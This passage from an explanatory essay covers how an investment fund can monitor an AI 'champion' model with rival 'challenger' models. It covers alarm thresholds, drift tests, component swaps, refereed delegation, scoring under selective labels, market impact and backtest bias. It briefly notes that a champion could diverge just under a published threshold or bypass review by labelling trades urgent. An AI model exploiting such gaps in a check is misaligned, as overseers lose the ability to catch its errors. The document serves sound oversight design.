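If the office has the models' forecasts and risk estimates on record, it can see how small the underlying disagreement is in this example. It could also find disagreements that don't show up in the weights. A challenger that forecast an extra return of 4.9% on shares and a volatility of 21.6% would put 70% of the fund in shares. The champion, which forecast 4.2% and 20%, chose the same weight because its lower return forecast is offset by its lower volatility forecast.

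To test whether the champion's reported forecasts drive its trades, the office can run the optimiser's formula backwards and calculate the implied forecast as m = k × s² × w, where s is volatility and w is the weight. If volatility is 20% and k is 1.5, a weight of 70% implies a forecast of 4.2%. If the champion's reported forecast is 3% and its requested weight is still 70%, the mismatch needs an explanation.

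### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the fund can start from the usual gap between the models in shadow mode. Suppose the ordinary gap in the weight of shares averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the champion makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and that each error shifts the gap by 8 points in the same direction. Leaving out the challenger's own errors for simplicity, the results would be:

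| Gap that triggers an alarm | Reviews per year | Errors flagged | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 219 | 45 | 21% |
| 6 points | 81 | 37 | 46% |
| 9 points | 21 | 18 | 88% |

Lowering the threshold from 6 points to 4 would flag eight more errors but require 138 more reviews. An office that can do about 80 careful reviews a year should choose 6 points. If it chose 4 and skimmed 219 cases, it might catch fewer errors than it would at 6. An office with a larger staff could reasonably choose the lower threshold, depending on how much a missed error costs.

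These figures depend on how large errors are, which the fund won't know at first. It does know how many reviews its staff can complete, so it can set the first threshold to trigger about that many, then adjust it as reviews show which divergences involved mistakes. Different kinds of decision will need different thresholds, since two models may normally agree closely about currencies and much less closely about property.

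Part of the ordinary gap comes from the models' inconsistency. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran an AI agent seven times on 18 questions about companies and their accounts, without changing anything between runs. Its answers met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. They also tested an automatic procedure for improving the agent, which accepted any change that raised accuracy by one percentage point in a single run. Because identical runs differed by as much as 12 points, the procedure could easily accept a useless change. It raised accuracy by 14 points on the original questions but by only 1.5 points on nine new ones, too little to distinguish from chance.

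If a fund set its threshold within this noise, its reviewers would investigate random variation. The fund could reduce the noise by running each model several times and averaging the answers. If the runs vary independently, averaging four runs halves the random part of the spread. But averaging won't remove a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. In six of the seven runs, for example, the agent read Amazon's accounts for the wrong financial period.

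Alarms will also cluster in market crashes, when estimates of risk rise and models trained on different periods may diverge on almost everything. If volatilities double, the same difference in weights produces twice the tracking error. Raising the threshold to keep the number of alarms constant would weaken the check when mistakes are most expensive. It would be better to keep the threshold, review the largest gaps first, and leave some spare capacity for reviews in normal times.

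If the threshold is published, the champion's builders also know how far their model can diverge without triggering a review. An office could counter this by reviewing a random sample of decisions just below the threshold. It should also review a few decisions on which all the models agree. If 3% of those decisions were wrong, 20 reviews a year would find an error only about every other year, so they are a weak safeguard and too few to measure what the alarms miss.

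### Catching a slow drift

A threshold for single decisions misses a small, steady bias, as JPMorgan's price tests did. A cumulative sum test catches it. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories use it to detect when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

Each month, the test adds the latest gap to a running total and subtracts a small allowance, a. The total never falls below zero:

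Total this month = max(0, last month's total + gap − a)

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The table shows two invented sequences of gaps, in percentage points, with an allowance of 1 and a limit of 5.

| Month | Steady lean: gap | Running total | Ordinary noise: gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
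| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 0 |

The steady lean raises an alarm in the sixth month, although no gap is larger than 3 points. A second total, with the signs reversed, would detect a lean in the other direction. If ordinary monthly gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and are unrelated from month to month, this test detects a steady lean of 2 points after about six months on average. The two totals together would raise a false alarm about once in 19 years, according to a standard approximation.

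In practice, gaps between portfolios are correlated from month to month. If Challenger B's team is more cautious about shares than the champion's builders, its portfolio may hold less in shares for a decade, and the test will raise an alarm every few months. Once the office has investigated such a gap and found a defensible reason, it can subtract the usual gap before running the test again. It should record the reason and an expiry date. Otherwise, if the champion takes slightly more risk each year, the office could accept each increase as normal.

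### Swapping one part at a time

The office should first rerun both models on the frozen data and check that they had the same limits and objective. If the gap remains, it can swap the models' components one at a time, starting with the data, then the forecasts, the risk model and the optimiser.

Suppose Challenger B reached 60% partly through a lower forecast and partly through a higher estimate of risk.

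| Forecast of extra return | Estimated volatility | Weight in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Champion's, 4.2% | Champion's, 20% | 70.0% |
| Challenger's, 3.9% | Champion's, 20% | 65.0% |
| Champion's, 4.2% | Challenger's, 20.8% | 64.7% |
| Challenger's, 3.9% | Challenger's, 20.8% | 60.1% |

The forecast and the risk estimate each account for about half of the gap. The split depends on which is changed first. Changing the forecast moves the weight by 5.0 points if it is changed first, and by 4.6 if it is changed after the risk estimate. Averaging over both orders gives 4.8 points for the forecast and 5.1 for the risk estimate.

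The order matters much more when a limit restricts the portfolio. Suppose the fund may not hold more than 70% in shares. The champion forecasts a return of 5.0% and a volatility of 20%, so it would hold 83% without the cap. Swapping in a challenger's return forecast of 4.3% would lower the uncapped weight to 72%, and swapping in only its volatility forecast of 21.6% would lower it to 71%. In both cases the actual weight stays at 70%. Swapping in both forecasts lowers it to 61%. A reviewer who tested each forecast separately would conclude that neither mattered.

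The office should therefore test combinations as well as single swaps. With two versions of each of the four components, there are only 16 combinations, which a computer can run quickly.

Pellegrino, Vannucci and Siciliano (2026), in *From Efficient Frontier to Fragile Frontier*, used a more elaborate version of this test on a portfolio of eight exchange-traded funds. They varied the errors in the forecasts and risk estimates, the cap on each holding, and a penalty on concentrated portfolios, with 3,072 runs for each return target. For each input, they calculated the share of the variation it caused alone and the share it caused including its interactions with the other inputs. A large difference between the two shares means that the input matters mainly in combination with others.

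The penalty on concentrated portfolios had the most influence at modest return targets, while the cap and the return forecasts became more important at ambitious ones. These results depend on how widely Pellegrino and colleagues varied each input, so a fund shouldn't adopt their ranking. But the results show that two teams could agree about markets and still propose different portfolios because of settings that nobody outside the teams has looked at.

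Swapping parts is harder with an AI system that goes from documents to trades in one process. The office can still exchange the data, or give the champion the challenger's forecasts and ask for a new portfolio. It could also ask another AI model to read the champion's records and find the mistake. Galeone and colleagues tried this on 20 failed attempts by their finance agent. After one model had diagnosed the failures, four AI readers that had not seen its diagnosis named the same fault in 75 of 80 comparisons. They were much less consistent about where in the record the fault occurred.

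According to one of the AI model's diagnoses, correcting a single decision would make every later check in that attempt succeed. This was plausible but wrong, because in another attempt at the same question the agent made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks. Reading the record can suggest a cause, but the office should change the suspected part and run the system again before accepting it.

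### What a weak referee can settle

Computer scientists have a method for settling a dispute between two fast computers using a much slower one. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) developed a practical version, in which the slow computer's user gets the right answer as long as at least one of several faster computers is honest. The method takes its name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

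Suppose two computers run the same program from the same starting point for a million steps and report different results. There must be a first step at which they diverged. A referee compares short fingerprints of their memory after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the first difference came later, and otherwise it came earlier. The referee then repeats the comparison at the midpoint of the remaining half. About 20 comparisons are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Finally, the referee performs the one disputed step itself and sees which computer got it wrong.

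The referee doesn't have to understand the whole calculation, which makes the method attractive to auditors who are less capable than the system they are checking. But it works only if both computers run the same program, so that each step has one correct result. Two separately built fund managers follow different steps, so the referee would find a difference at step one and learn nothing from it.

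Two copies of the same AI model can disagree simply because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and different chips often use different orders. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to AI models by making every chip use the same order. Fixing the order made training and ordinary use of a language model with about a billion parameters roughly 60% slower on the chip tested. The referee had to repeat only one small operation, which took about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

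*TAO* (2025) describes another approach, which tolerates small differences. It measures how much honest runs normally differ at each operation and calls for further search when a difference is larger. Knight and Leveson took a simpler approach with their missile programs, giving all the programmers the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision, because rounding had produced apparent failures in an earlier experiment.

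A fund could use refereed delegation to check that it is running the champion it approved. A second data centre would run the same model on the same inputs, and the office would investigate any mismatch. This could expose tampering or a faulty machine, but it couldn't show whether the approved model invests well.

For rival models, the fund can borrow the idea of searching for the first difference. Both teams would report their data, forecasts, risk estimates and weights in an agreed format, and the office would look for the first stage at which they differ by more than usual. The office would start its questions there, but finding that stage doesn't settle the disagreement, because there may be several reasonable ways to make a forecast.

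*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a problem closer to the fund's, in which a weak judge has to choose the more accurate of two opaque models. Two powerful helpers, at least one of them honest, report the models' predictions and the true values. If their reports conflict, the judge checks one of the disputed values and then relies on the helper who was right. The method needs only one check against the truth, which in the paper's example is an expensive experiment on a protein, but the judge must be able to make that check at the time. The fund cannot check next year's share returns today.

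Some facts behind a dispute can be checked immediately, such as a company's reported debt or yesterday's closing price. The review office could ask each team to list the factual claims it thinks the other got wrong, then check the most important ones. It should check several, because an honest team can make a mistake. In the mathematical version, the honest helper never errs, so one check is enough to show which helper to trust.

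### Turning an argument into dated forecasts

The rest of the dispute is about the future. Waiting for returns won't settle it, because even a century of returns would be consistent with both the champion's forecast and Challenger B's.

The office can instead look for another forecast on which the two models differ and whose outcome will be known sooner. For example, the champion's forecast may be more optimistic because it is based on falling inflation. Each team then gives a probability that the first official inflation figure for December will be below 2.5%, with the champion's team giving 70% and the challenger's 40%. The office should settle the source, date and wording beforehand so that nobody can argue about the outcome.

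Swapping components between the models can show which forecasting questions are worth asking. If the challenger's portfolio moves from 60% to 67% in shares when it adopts the champion's inflation forecast, then the difference in inflation forecasts is the main cause of the disagreement. If its portfolio hardly changes, a question about inflation might be easy to score, but the office wouldn't learn much about the trade from the answer. The fund should also avoid questions about the price of anything it is about to buy, since its own purchases could make the forecast come true.

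A single answer is weak evidence of which model is better. If inflation falls below 2.5%, the evidence favours the champion by 70 to 40, or 1.75 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the challenger by 60 to 30, or 2 to 1. With 16 unrelated questions of this kind, the evidence would typically reach about 19 to 1 in favour of whichever model's probabilities were right. Questions about the same economy are seldom unrelated, so the fund would need more than 16, collected over many disputes, and the answers would usually arrive too late for the trade that prompted them.

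### What to do with the trade in the meantime

Some systems have a safe state to return to when their computers produce different results. Knight and Leveson explain that the A310's flap control can disconnect because the crew has backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red, which delayed trains but kept them safe.

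A fund cannot put its portfolio on hold during a review, because the market keeps changing the weights even if the fund makes no trades. For example, a fund with 70% in shares and 30% in bonds would have about 65% in shares after share prices fell by a fifth, assuming bonds kept their value. If the champion was trying to reduce risk, blocking its trade would leave that risk in place. The fund therefore needs to decide in advance what happens while a review is under way.

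The office could make a smaller trade. Suppose the champion wants 70% in shares, Challenger B wants 60%, and the office has no idea which is right. Choosing one would lose nothing if the choice was right and $300 million a year if it was wrong, an average of $150 million. Holding 65% would lose $75 million a year in either case. Averaging the two works well when both portfolios are reasonable, but not when one is plainly an error, because half of an absurd trade may still be very large. It also rewards exaggeration, since a rival team that expects the office to average might propose 50% in order to get 60%.

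A safer rule is to carry out only the part of the trade that both models' targets require. If the fund now holds 55% in shares, both targets are at least 60%, so the fund can buy 5 points and leave the rest for the review. If it now holds 66%, the champion's target requires buying and the challenger's requires selling, so the fund should wait. The challenger's target then limits the champion's trade without causing any trade that the champion's target doesn't require.

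Waiting costs less than it might seem, at least for slow decisions. If the champion is right, holding 60% in shares instead of 70% has an expected cost of $300 million a year, or about $12 million over two weeks. But over the same two weeks, luck would typically move the difference between the two portfolios by about $4 billion either way, so a sensible delay could look like a terrible mistake afterwards. The fund's owners should judge the office by what it knew at the time, or its staff will soon learn to approve everything.

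Some trades can't wait for a review. If the champion predicts that a share will join a major index on Friday, a two-week review would miss the opportunity. The fund could allow urgent trades to go ahead within a small money limit. The champion shouldn't decide which trades are urgent, since that would let it bypass the check.

The third possibility is to return to the reference portfolio, a simple and cheap mix of index funds. This can still lose money. A portfolio with 70% in shares loses 14% of its value if share prices fall by a fifth and bonds stay level. But auditors can understand the reference portfolio, and the fund can run it without the champion. Switching to it may be expensive. If selling $100 billion of shares pushed the average selling price down by 0.5%, the fund would lose $500 million, more than a year's cost of holding the wrong one of the two portfolios in the example.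 A single unexplained gap doesn't justify switching, but a confirmed fault that affects many decisions might, and even then the fund could move gradually.

The office also needs a deadline for each review. With 80 alarms a year and two weeks for each review, about three decisions would be on hold at any time, and in a crisis there could be thirty. If a missed deadline counted as approval, an overloaded office would let through the trades it most needed to examine. If it counted as a veto, the fund could be unable to act for weeks. The best compromise is probably to carry out the agreed part of a trade immediately and cancel the rest if the review misses its deadline. The champion could then propose the trade again with new data, and the challengers would respond again.

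## How can a challenger be scored when only the champion's trades are made?

A review office that handles alarms will want to know which challengers deserve its attention. Lenders have trouble telling because they can't score a challenger on applicants the champion rejected. If the challenger would have lent to one of them, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and here the champion's decisions determine which outcomes anyone records. The same thing happens in courts. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, if a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one learns whether the defendant would have turned up if released.

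The problem affects only some of the challenger's decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When a new model rejected a loan that the company's loan officers had approved, its judgement was easy to check because the officers had made the loan and recorded the outcome. If the model approved a loan that the officers had rejected, there was no outcome to check it against.

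Suppose a challenger would accept 600 applicants. The champion accepted 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted, and rejected the other 100. The challenger's default rate could be anywhere from 25/600, or 4%, if all 100 would have repaid, to 125/600, or 21%, if none would have. The records alone can't narrow that range, and it is wider when the champion rejected a larger share of the applicants the challenger would accept.

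### Guessing the missing outcomes, or paying for them

Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applications normally and rejected 18,047. It had also approved 1,967 at random, including some from people it would usually have turned down. Of the borrowers accepted normally, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

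The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a bad borrower, and it produced the worst model. Only four of the nine methods did better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success evaluating models than building them. Their evaluation method fills in each missing outcome at random, according to the current model's estimate of that applicant's risk, and repeats this many times. Its typical error in predicting the share of bad loans among the best-rated applicants was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when they ignored the rejected applicants. They could verify this only because Monedo had made the random loans.

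Random approval solves the problem because the lender sees outcomes for every kind of applicant, but it is expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 borrowers fell behind, compared with about 770 at the normal rate. Kozodoi and colleagues assume a $375 loan at 17% interest in their profit calculations. If the lender loses half of what a bad borrower owes, the 530 extra bad loans cost about $117,000. A lender might happily pay that for a reliable test, but a public fund that made one large investment at random could lose thousands of times as much.

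### What a fund sees in shadow mode

A fund has one advantage over a lender, which is that share prices are public. If the champion rejects a share, the fund can still see what that share earned over the following year. A challenger in shadow mode can therefore build up a complete record of imaginary trades in shares and bonds. For assets without a public price, the fund has the same problem as the lender. If the champion declines to buy an office building, the fund may never learn what the building would have earned.

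The fund also has the champion's inputs frozen and on file. A loan officer, by contrast, may react to something in an interview that never reaches the files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this problem, which may mean that a model's accuracy can be narrowed only to a range. The fund has this problem only where human reviewers changed a decision for reasons they didn't write down.

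However, the imaginary record uses the prices that existed without the challenger's trades. D'Amour notes that the usual methods assume a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcomes of others. That assumption is reasonable for small loans to strangers, but when a large investor places an order, it changes the prices of the assets being bought, including the price of the rest of the same order.

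### The square-root rule

Market impact is the change in price that an order causes. Its size follows a surprisingly simple rule:

Price change = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

The constant c is usually near 1. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule on eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found an average c of 0.84. They also fitted the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of share data. The average was 0.489, slightly below the 0.5 of an exact square root, and their simulations suggest that the shortfall comes from the limited amount of data per share.

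Take a company whose shares trade $4 billion a day with 2% daily volatility. The extra cost in the table is two-thirds of the final price rise, because the early part of the order goes through at lower prices.

| Order | Share of a day's trading | Price rise | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 6% | 0.42% | $0.7 million |
| $1 billion | 25% | 0.84% | $5.6 million |
| $4 billion | 100% | 1.68% | $45 million |

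An order four times as large costs eight times as much. A shadow record leaves out these costs, so it overstates the returns of a challenger that trades heavily. The fund can subtract an estimate of the costs from the challenger's returns, but the estimate will be rough. When Sato and Kanazawa averaged c across traders instead of shares, they got 1.5, which would nearly double every cost in the table.

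*The "double" square-root law* (2025) adds evidence, also from Tokyo, that the effect comes from the trading itself and not from what the trader knows. If so, the challenger's purchases would have raised prices whether or not its forecasts were right, so the fund should make the deduction even for trades that turned out well.

Impact distorts the champion's record too. Suppose the fund already owns $20 billion of the company and buys another $1 billion. The 0.84% price rise adds $168 million to the value of the existing holding, 30 times the cost of the trade. The champion seems to have made money at once, but much of the gain would vanish if the fund tried to sell. A fund that owns a large part of a market partly sets its prices, so it can't use them as an independent measure of its decisions.

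When the champion's buying pushes up a share's price, a challenger that holds the share on paper gets the same gain. Shadow returns therefore favour challengers that resemble the champion, and a fund that chose challengers by their shadow returns would gradually end up with challengers less independent of the champion.

### Reweighting the champion's record

Websites have a similar problem when they want to judge a new recommendation system from the records of the old one. Their standard tool is inverse-propensity estimation, which gives each observed result more weight if the new system would have been likelier to choose that action:

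Estimate = average of (challenger's probability of the action / champion's probability of the action) × result

Suppose the champion randomly carries out 80% of its large orders quickly and 20% slowly, while the challenger would split them evenly. Quick orders cost 0.6% on average and slow ones 0.4%. Each quick order gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each slow one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Over 100 of the champion's orders, the estimate of the challenger's average cost is (80 × 0.625 × 0.6% + 20 × 2.5 × 0.4%) / 100, or 0.5%, which is exactly what an even split would cost.

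Now suppose the champion always trades quickly. Each order gets a weight of 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.3%. The slow orders are missing from the record, so the formula counts their cost as zero, and collecting more data doesn't reduce the error. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that this error always equals the expected result of the actions the live system never takes, which here is half of 0.4%, or 0.2%.

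A challenger is hardest to score when the champion always carries out its single best plan. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) illustrates this with a system that ranks three items. The live system only ever shows one of the six possible orders, so simple reweighting can't estimate the value of the other five.

The fund could make the champion choose at random now and then, but it should limit the choice to options that its challengers might plausibly pick. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a website with 10,000 possible recommendations. A thousand observations from a system that randomised among ten promising options gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that randomised among all of them.

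Choosing at random when to follow a challenger is unsuitable for big decisions. If the fund did so on a tenth of 80 disputed decisions a year, it would get only eight results, each with a weight of ten, and someone would have to explain to parliament that the fund had moved $100 billion because of a random draw. The method works much better for details of trading, such as how fast to carry out an order, because those choices are small and frequent and their costs are known within days.

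### How long returns take to decide

Suppose the fund somehow had perfect records of what each model would have earned. It would still need to separate skill from luck. The usual yardstick is the information ratio (IR), a manager's average yearly excess return divided by the volatility of that excess. After T years, the standard error of the average is the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, IR × √T. By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence of more than luck, so the time required is

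T = (2 / IR)²

| Information ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 100 |

These figures are optimistic. A manager with a true ratio of 0.5 has only about an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 after 16 years, and would need about 32 years for an 80% chance. If the teams rebuild their models every year, no model will have a record that long.

Comparing the champion with Challenger B would take far longer. On the champion's own assumptions, its risk-adjusted edge was only 0.03% a year, against a volatility of 2%. For that ratio, 0.015, the formula gives nearly 18,000 years.

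### Giving each challenger some real money

The fund could let each challenger invest a small part of its $1 trillion, say $1 billion. The challenger would then pay real trading costs, and its team would have to deal with orders that fail or arrive late. But its orders would be about a thousandth the size of the fund's, and by the square-root rule they would move prices only about 1/32 as much, so good results with $1 billion may not hold at $1 trillion. The years in the table apply here as well. Live trading also brings extra costs for the fund, which a later section covers.

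In the meantime the fund might draw conclusions too early. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies when a lender should switch to a new model that uses extra data and improves as the data accumulate. At each check the lender can switch, discard the challenger or wait. A rule that looked only at current results sometimes discarded promising challengers because early estimates were noisy. A rule that also projected the recent trend was more stable and came close to the best possible result. A fund has far less evidence than a lender with thousands of loan outcomes, so dismissing a rival team after one bad year would be much harder to justify.

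Researchers have run AI traders in live markets, but only briefly. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in 50-day experiments that models that did well in one market did not reliably do well in others, and that high scores on general tests of AI ability didn't necessarily mean better trading. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), AI agents often beat buying and holding the same asset. The most consistent agent earned 8.6% on Tesla shares and 9.5% on shares in BioMarin, a drug company, but results varied widely with the agent's design and the asset it traded.

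Such tests can't settle much. By the formula, an information ratio of 2, which would be exceptional if sustained for years, gives a t-statistic of only 0.9 over 50 trading days. Both tests date from late 2025, so their rankings may no longer hold for current models. Their most useful lesson for a fund is not to pick a challenger by general test scores or assume that success with American shares will carry over to bonds.

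### Why backtests flatter language models

A backtest runs a strategy on past data and calculates what it would have earned. A team can test 30 years of decisions in an afternoon, but backtests tend to exaggerate performance. A team that tries 100 worthless strategies should expect two or three of them to reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck. Language models add another problem, because their training data may include what happened after each decision being tested.

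Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published trading agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose between 13% and 14%. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period, which came after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

Two periods could differ for other reasons, so the researchers also tested the models' memory directly. They asked GPT-4o and two rival models 2,000 questions about past market events, such as Nvidia's closing share price on a given day. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of news. When the researchers altered the agents' inputs, such as by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones, the agents still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. This last result is weaker evidence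 of memory, because an agent might ignore its inputs for other reasons.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models recalled past economic figures almost exactly, even when the researchers masked identifying details or told the models to respect a cutoff date. Survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist, also inflates results. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that in another testing project, FINSABER, much of the models' apparent outperformance disappeared once the testers controlled for both survivorship and look-ahead bias.

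Lenders avoid part of this problem by testing models on later loans than the ones used to build them. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) chooses between a champion and its challengers this way, although a common measure of default takes 12 months to observe. A language model's test period would have to begin after its training text ends. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) points out that the long backtest is contaminated by the training text, while the clean period is too short to prove much. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 0.5 after one clean year.

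One proposed partial remedy is to prompt the model for what it has memorized about a share on a given date, then subtract the influence of that memory from its answer. A test of this method compared eleven models' rankings by risk-adjusted return in 2010–2020 with their rankings in 2025, after their training had ended. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without the correction and 0.85 with it. So even backtests contaminated by memory put the models in roughly the right order, at least for American shares in that one year, although they exaggerated the returns. A fund might use backtests to reject a clearly bad challenger, but not to estimate how much a good one would earn.

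Comparisons between models with different training dates need even more caution, since the newer model may win simply because its training data covers more of the test period. Some researchers train models only on text from before the test period, one of several remedies that *FINCOSMOS* (2026) surveys. A challenger whose training data ended in 2015 could have a ten-year backtest without this problem, but it would be an older and probably weaker model.

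### Scoring forecasts instead of portfolios

Dated forecasts, which the review office can already use to narrow a dispute, avoid the memory problem because the outcomes aren't known when the forecasts are made. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models this way on official economic statistics before their release. To compare models, the fund needs a rule for scoring probabilities against outcomes, and some obvious rules are bad.

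Suppose a team believes there is a 70% chance that inflation will fall. If the fund penalises the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if inflation falls and 0 if it doesn't, the team can lower its expected penalty by exaggerating. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, which squares the gap. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses it to rate language models' forecasts on prediction markets. If a team's true belief is q and it states p, its expected penalty is

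q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the answer, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The expected penalty is now 0.21 for an honest answer and 0.30 for an answer of 100%.

Forecasts also accumulate much faster than yearly returns. Suppose the events are close to even odds, one model gives exactly the right probabilities, and another is always 10 percentage points off. The expected difference in their Brier scores is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes about 400 questions. If the second model is 30 points off, it takes about 45. A fund that attached one question to each of its 1,000 yearly decisions could reach a t-statistic of 2 within a year in either case, but only if the questions were unrelated.

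Forecast scores may not show how well a model would manage the fund. A model might predict next month's inflation very well and still be poor at deciding how much of a country's savings to hold in shares for a decade. The fund can reduce this risk by choosing questions whose answers would change the portfolio, but it still won't be able to score the longest-term judgements.

### Scoring the check itself

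A challenger's job is to expose the champion's mistakes, so the fund should also try to measure what share of them it catches. The selective labels problem arises again, because the office seldom investigates decisions on which the models agree.

One solution is to test the challenger on deliberate errors. The fund could run copies of the champion, each with a hidden fault such as AXA Rosenberg's mix-up between decimals and percentages, and count how many differ enough from the challenger to raise an alarm. If the challenger exposed 30 of 50 faults, its catch rate on planted faults would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The fund would have the result in days.

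This shows whether the challenger would expose faults that only the champion has. To look for shared weaknesses, the fund could run a test in which every team's data contains the same mistake, such as a company's debt with a digit missing, and see which models detect it. The staff can plant only the mistakes they think of, so a good result wouldn't show how the challengers would handle other kinds of error.

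## Must a challenger be as capable as the champion?

A challenger that is worse at investing than the champion can still catch more of the champion's errors than an equally good challenger would, as long as it makes different mistakes from the champion. The drawback is false alarms, and the number of them per real error grows as the champion improves.

### One equal challenger and one weaker one

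Suppose the champion gets 5% of its 1,000 yearly decisions wrong, and the fund can hire one of two rival teams. The first team's challenger is as accurate as the champion but works similarly, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6. The second team's challenger is wrong four times as often but works so differently that ρ is only 0.1. The formula for joint errors gives these results.

| | Equal challenger | Weaker challenger |
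|---|---|---|
| Challenger's error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Correlation with the champion's errors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Champion's errors caught, out of 50 | 19 (38%) | 31 (63%) |
| Decisions that raise an alarm | 38 (3.8%) | 213 (21%) |
| Alarm precision | 50% | 15% |

The weaker challenger exposes 12 more errors and causes 175 more reviews, or about 14 extra reviews per extra error. That could be worthwhile for a fund in which one mistake may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But an office that can complete only 80 reviews a year would have to choose among 213 alarms. If it chose at random, it would find about 12 errors, fewer than the 19 it would find by reviewing every alarm from the equally capable challenger. The weaker challenger would become the better choice only if the office could complete about 130 reviews a year.

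These figures assume that every decision is a yes-or-no question, that the error rates never change, and that a review always reveals which model was right. Portfolio weights can be wrong by a little or a lot, so an office could review the largest gaps first and probably do better than by choosing at random. But a weaker model's error rate might rise faster than the champion's in a crisis.

### A champion that is nearly always right

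Now suppose the champion improves until only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, or five a year. The challenger is still wrong 20% of the time, and the two models' errors are unrelated. The challenger catches four of the five errors, a catch rate of 80%. But it raises 203 alarms in total, so its precision is 2%.

When errors are unrelated, the office can calculate its workload from the odds that each model is wrong, e / (1 − e):

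Reviews per real error = 1 + (challenger's odds of being wrong / champion's odds of being wrong)

The challenger's odds of being wrong are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the champion's are about 0.005, so the office needs about 51 reviews to find one real error. Each time the champion halves its error rate, the number of reviews roughly doubles unless the challenger improves too.

The 80% catch rate is also sensitive to ρ, and would fall to 24% if ρ were 0.1 instead of zero. The champion makes so few errors that all five could easily fall among the 200 decisions the challenger gets wrong. A ρ of 0.14 would be reassuringly low between two equally accurate models, but here it would mean that the challenger gets all five of those decisions wrong too and catches none of the errors.

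A weaker challenger's errors will probably overlap somewhat with an excellent champion's, because the champion will err mostly on hard decisions, which the weaker model probably gets wrong too. By comparison, a challenger that matched the new champion's 0.5% error rate, with ρ at 0.6, would catch two of the five errors and raise only four alarms a year.

### Checking can be easier than deciding

So far the challenger has had to answer the whole question itself. But for some parts of a fund manager's work, a checker can confirm an answer it couldn't have found itself.

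The optimiser is a good example. Finding the best weights for thousands of assets takes a long search, but confirming them takes one pass through the list. At the best weights, and ignoring any limits, moving a little more money into any asset brings no further gain. In the earlier example with only shares and bonds, the gain from slightly raising the weight in shares, w, is

m − k × s² × w

where m is the forecast extra return, k the fund's dislike of risk and s the volatility. With the champion's figures and a weight of 70%, this is 0.042 − 0.042, or zero, so the optimiser has done its job. At 60% it would be 0.006, which means that the optimiser should have bought more shares. A very simple program can run this test on a very sophisticated optimiser.

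Many facts are also harder to find than to check. Finding one unusual loan in thousands of annual reports takes skill or great patience, but a clerk with a page number can confirm that the loan is there.

A challenger can check the champion's return forecasts only by making its own, so a poor forecaster will be a poor checker of them. The usefulness of a weaker challenger therefore depends largely on how many of the champion's errors are not forecasting errors.

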